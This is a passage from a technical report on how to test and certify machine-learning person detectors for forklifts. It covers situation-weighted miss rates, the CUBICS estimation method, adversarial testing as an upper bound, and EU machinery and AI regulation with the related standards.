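|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 1% | 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dustier workplace | 3% | 0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Test suite | 50% | 0.50 × 20% + 0.50 × 0.1% | 10% |

The camera is the same in all three rows. The suite's 10% does not predict the figure at either workplace, and a manufacturer who measured 0.3% at one site can't promise the same figure at the other.

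The weights must be shares of encounters, not of working hours. Dust often rises because somebody is sweeping or cutting, so a site that is dusty 1% of the time could easily have 3% of its encounters in dust.

Rare situations need fewer tests. After 100 tests in dust without a miss, the miss rate in dust could still be as high as 3%, but at a weight of 1% this adds only 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. Clear air needs about 10,000 tests for the same precision. A suite with a high share of dust therefore measures the overall rate efficiently, provided the tester applies the weights afterwards.

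Weighting corrects for the mix of situations but not for how the tester chose cases within each one. If the tester kept only the dust pictures that had fooled earlier detectors, the 20% figure would be too high even for dust. The Fraunhofer group's 25% has this problem because the group chose situations in which detectors performed poorly. To estimate a field rate, testers need a random sample from each situation, and they should keep the deliberately chosen failures separate.

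### CUBICS: one estimate for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) develops this kind of weighting into a method that updates its estimates as field data arrive. All three authors work at Fraunhofer IKS, the institute with the robot-arm cameras. The model can run in *shadow mode*, processing real sensor data and recording its results without controlling the machine. On a forklift, the driver or a conventional scanner would keep control while the model's results were collected as evidence.

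Engineers first divide the operating domain into situations, such as "rain, night". For each one, they count the people the model found, $r$, and the people it missed, $s$. The estimated detection rate $E$ and the uncertainty $u$ are

$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Without data, the estimate $E$ is 50% and the uncertainty $u$ is 1. As the counts grow, $E$ approaches the measured rate and $u$ approaches zero. The uncertainty shows how much of the estimate still depends on the starting assumption, so it is not a margin of error.

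The group tested the method on road images from the public BDD100K dataset, using a recent version of the YOLO detector. The table shows the results for people.

| Situation | People | Found | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
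| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog does not show in the overall figure. Herd and colleagues use fog as an example of detection that looks adequate but rests on too few data, yet a rate of 25% does not look adequate. Even 22 people are enough to suggest a real weakness, because the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%. The interval would be wider if several of the 22 appeared in the same picture.

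The detector's 35% miss rate is the share of labelled people it missed in individual pictures, with distant and mostly hidden people counted the same as everyone else. A vehicle gets many pictures of the same person, so the rate is not the share of pedestrians it would fail to brake for. To estimate that, a truck manufacturer would have to count missed encounters.

The weighted average over all situations was also 65.3%, as it had to be, because the weights came from the same pictures as the detection rates. The experiment therefore does not test whether the method can predict the rate at a site with a different mixture of situations, which would be its most useful application. For a site with 50% clear days, 40% rainy nights and 10% foggy dawns, the table would give 58%. Herd and colleagues conclude that their method gives a more accurate assessment than the pooled figure, but they had no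 independent field rate to compare either with. They do show that the method's estimate of uncertainty is larger, about 21 times as large for people.

In a separate simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 cycles. This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, including the assumption that the current situation is always known.

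On a real truck, that information can be wrong. If the system misses a person when it is 80% sure that it is raining, the method adds 0.8 of a miss to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. Errors matter most where data are scarce. If 1% of the people from clear days ended up in the count for foggy dawns, the estimate for foggy dawns would rise from 25% to about 51%. Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty increases with such errors, but by their formula it would fall from 0.083 to 0.03 in this case, making the wrong estimate look better supported.

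The method also never discards old evidence, so a camera that has slowly degraded can keep a good record for a long time. The number of situations multiplies with every new factor, as it does in situation coverage, and the total includes only the situations that engineers have defined. Herd and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest giving less weight to older data.

### Adversarial noise as an upper limit

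Meyers and colleagues proposed a test that takes much less work. Dust, lens flare or a failing sensor can change a picture in ways that happen to mislead the model. An attack is a search for the most harmful small change, so they argue that the failure rate under attack is an upper bound on the rate in real use. They use the rate on clean pictures as the lower bound. A tester would run several attacks and reject any model whose failure rate exceeds the limits in the standard.

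The tests used two standard sets of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles), with a simple model for the digits and a ResNet, a common type of image network, for the photographs. The tests ran eight kinds of attack against many versions of each model, using 100 pictures each time. The versions had different defences, such as training on noisy pictures or reporting only confident answers.

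No defence helped against every attack. One attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the model's output, succeeded on 80% of the pictures even with a tight limit on the size of the change. Meyers and colleagues conclude that every ResNet version they tested fails to meet any reasonable definition of "safety-critical".

The real failure rate can exceed the adversarial rate for two reasons. First, the attacks may miss the worst change. Meyers and colleagues concede that their attacks are not provably optimal and at best underestimate the failure rate. Second, real disturbances can exceed the attack's limits. Mud on the lens, for example, can cover half a person. Ordinary disturbances can also do more damage than an attack. In the model-car experiment by Stocco and colleagues, changes in brightness, contrast and colour made the physical model car leave the track more often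 than the designed attack patterns did, although the comparison depends on the chosen strengths and on a single attack method.

The unit is also a problem because safety standards use hours of operation, which do not depend on the speed of the tester's computer. Meyers and colleagues instead divide the number of wrong answers by the computing time, which for attacked pictures appears to include the time taken to create the attack. If an attack fools the model on 80 of 100 pictures and takes half a second per picture, the rate is 1.6 failures per second. If it takes ten seconds per picture, the rate is 0.08, although the model is just as easy to fool. The paper reports that much of the improvement from the defences came from longer computing times, and that faster hardware would raise the failure rate.

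The method is not enough to approve a model either. Even if all 100 attacks failed, up to 3% of attacks could still succeed on other pictures. Meyers and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid huge test sets, but it does so only for rejecting models.

Their verdict on ResNet does not depend on the attacks. The network classified 99.83% of clean images correctly, so at ten images per second it would err about once a minute. That is far too often for a safety function that acts on single images, but most systems combine several. The result is also weak evidence about person detection, because none of the ten object classes in CIFAR-10 is a person. A truck manufacturer could still use such attacks to compare two versions of a model on the same computer.

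### What European law requires

The main law for a forklift sold in Europe will be the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It replaces a 2006 directive and becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the safety-equipment manufacturer Pilz (2023).

Manufacturers can assess compliance themselves for most machines. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists the categories that need an outside assessor. They include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A person detector that kept learning while in use on a truck would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the wording covers a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes, so manufacturers should settle this before choosing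 an assessment procedure.

The European Union's AI Act also originally applied to such detectors. It sets requirements for *high-risk* systems, including risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the Act apply directly.

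The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a *delegated act*, which fills in details of an existing law. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, give protection consistent with the AI Act, and reflect the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until there are machinery standards for AI, authorities will presume that a system meets the new machinery requirements for AI if its manufacturer follows the official standards for the AI Act.

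The legislators explain that the two laws might overlap, that machinery has specific needs, and that the rules for machines with AI should be simpler. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the Commission's original proposal also aimed to make digital rules simpler and more consistent.

The European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change in an article for Social Europe. The article describes an imagined forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The confederation argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, that the change followed lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, and that workers must now wait up to two years for equivalent rules. It adds that standards can explain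 how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace a missing one.

The delay has less to do with the decision to move machinery than the article suggests. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in products that stayed under the AI Act, to the same date of 2 August 2028. The requirements for forklifts would therefore have started just as late if the Omnibus had postponed them without moving machinery. The greater risk is that the delegated act will be late or incomplete. Parliament or the Council can also block it. In any of these cases, machinery could lack protections that other products receive automatically in August 2028.

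The confederation also worries about the definition of a *safety component*, because many of the requirements apply only to AI that meets it. The new definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. Automatic braking for pedestrians seems to fit both conditions. It is less clear whether a camera that only warns the driver qualifies, since the Omnibus excludes systems intended solely for user assistance and lets the provider determine the intended purpose. A manufacturer might try to avoid the requirements by describing a safety camera as a convenience.

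None of these provisions sets a maximum miss rate for person detection or a minimum number of tests. Both depend on standards and the assessor.

### A specification still in preparation

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part series on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC 22440, covering requirements, guidance and examples. The comment and voting period on a committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, still described the series as under development in a later announcement.

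Until it is finished, engineers can use an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It describes risks and methods for three uses of AI. On a forklift, they could look like this:

- A sensing model detects people and decides when to brake.
- AI steers the truck, and a conventional laser scanner stops it when someone is too close.
- Engineers use AI to design the braking system.

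According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, the requirements in the new series will cover the same uses. The second arrangement is the easiest to justify with current evidence because people's safety does not depend on the model alone. Meyers and colleagues maintain that each component must meet the standard on its own, which would leave little room for a backup to compensate for a weak model. The inclusion of conventional safeguards for AI systems suggests a more flexible approach.

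Manufacturers get a presumption of compliance in Europe only when the European Union officially recognises a standard or adopts its own specifications, so publication of the series would not be enough by itself.

### New certification schemes

In autumn 2026, several companies announced plans to produce certification evidence faster. They all have a commercial interest in these plans, and none of the announcements includes test results or a comparison with failures on real machines.

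TÜV SÜD is working with QuantPi, a German company that sells software for testing AI. The companies say the software describes a model's behaviour with statistical guarantees and confidence limits, without access to the model's internal parameters or training data. QuantPi's chief executive says a *notified body*, an organisation authorised to assess products under European law, has formally recognised this evidence.

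Confidence limits would improve on a single test score, but they only account for chance in the selection of test cases. They do not correct for a sample that lacks dust or workers in unusual clothing, or for wrong assumptions about how often such situations occur. Without access to the training data, a tester also can't check directly whether any test pictures were used in training. The announcement does not cover how the companies deal with these problems, or how many tests a person detector would have to pass.

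TÜV SÜD and Accenture (2026) presented a three-stage concept for assessing factories and mobile robots in simulation with Nvidia software. The first stage checks routes and clearances in a virtual copy of the site, the second simulates whole fleets to find hazards such as a worker trapped between robots, and the third tests individual robots under different loads, speeds, floors and lighting. The companies say the third stage can cover rare scenarios that would be impractical to test in reality.

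TÜV SÜD estimates that the process could bring production online up to 30% sooner, but the announcement gives no figures on whether the simulation finds the same dangers as a physical inspection. Layout problems such as a narrow passage are fairly easy to simulate. To predict when a camera will miss a person, the simulator must also reproduce glare, dust and clothing accurately enough. TÜV SÜD would keep responsibility for certification, but it would be judging evidence from a process it helped to design, so independent tests of the simulator would be particularly useful.

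B&I's *Sick und Nvidia entwickeln Dynamic Safety* reports that the German sensor manufacturer SICK and Nvidia are jointly investigating "dynamic safety", which should let robots and machines respond more flexibly to people nearby. SICK already builds virtual models of its sensors with Nvidia's simulator, and the partners want to combine the robots' own sensors with others installed around the site. A wall camera could detect a worker hidden from a truck by a rack, but the truck would then also depend on its connection to that camera. Tests would therefore have to include lost and delayed messages as well as missed detections.
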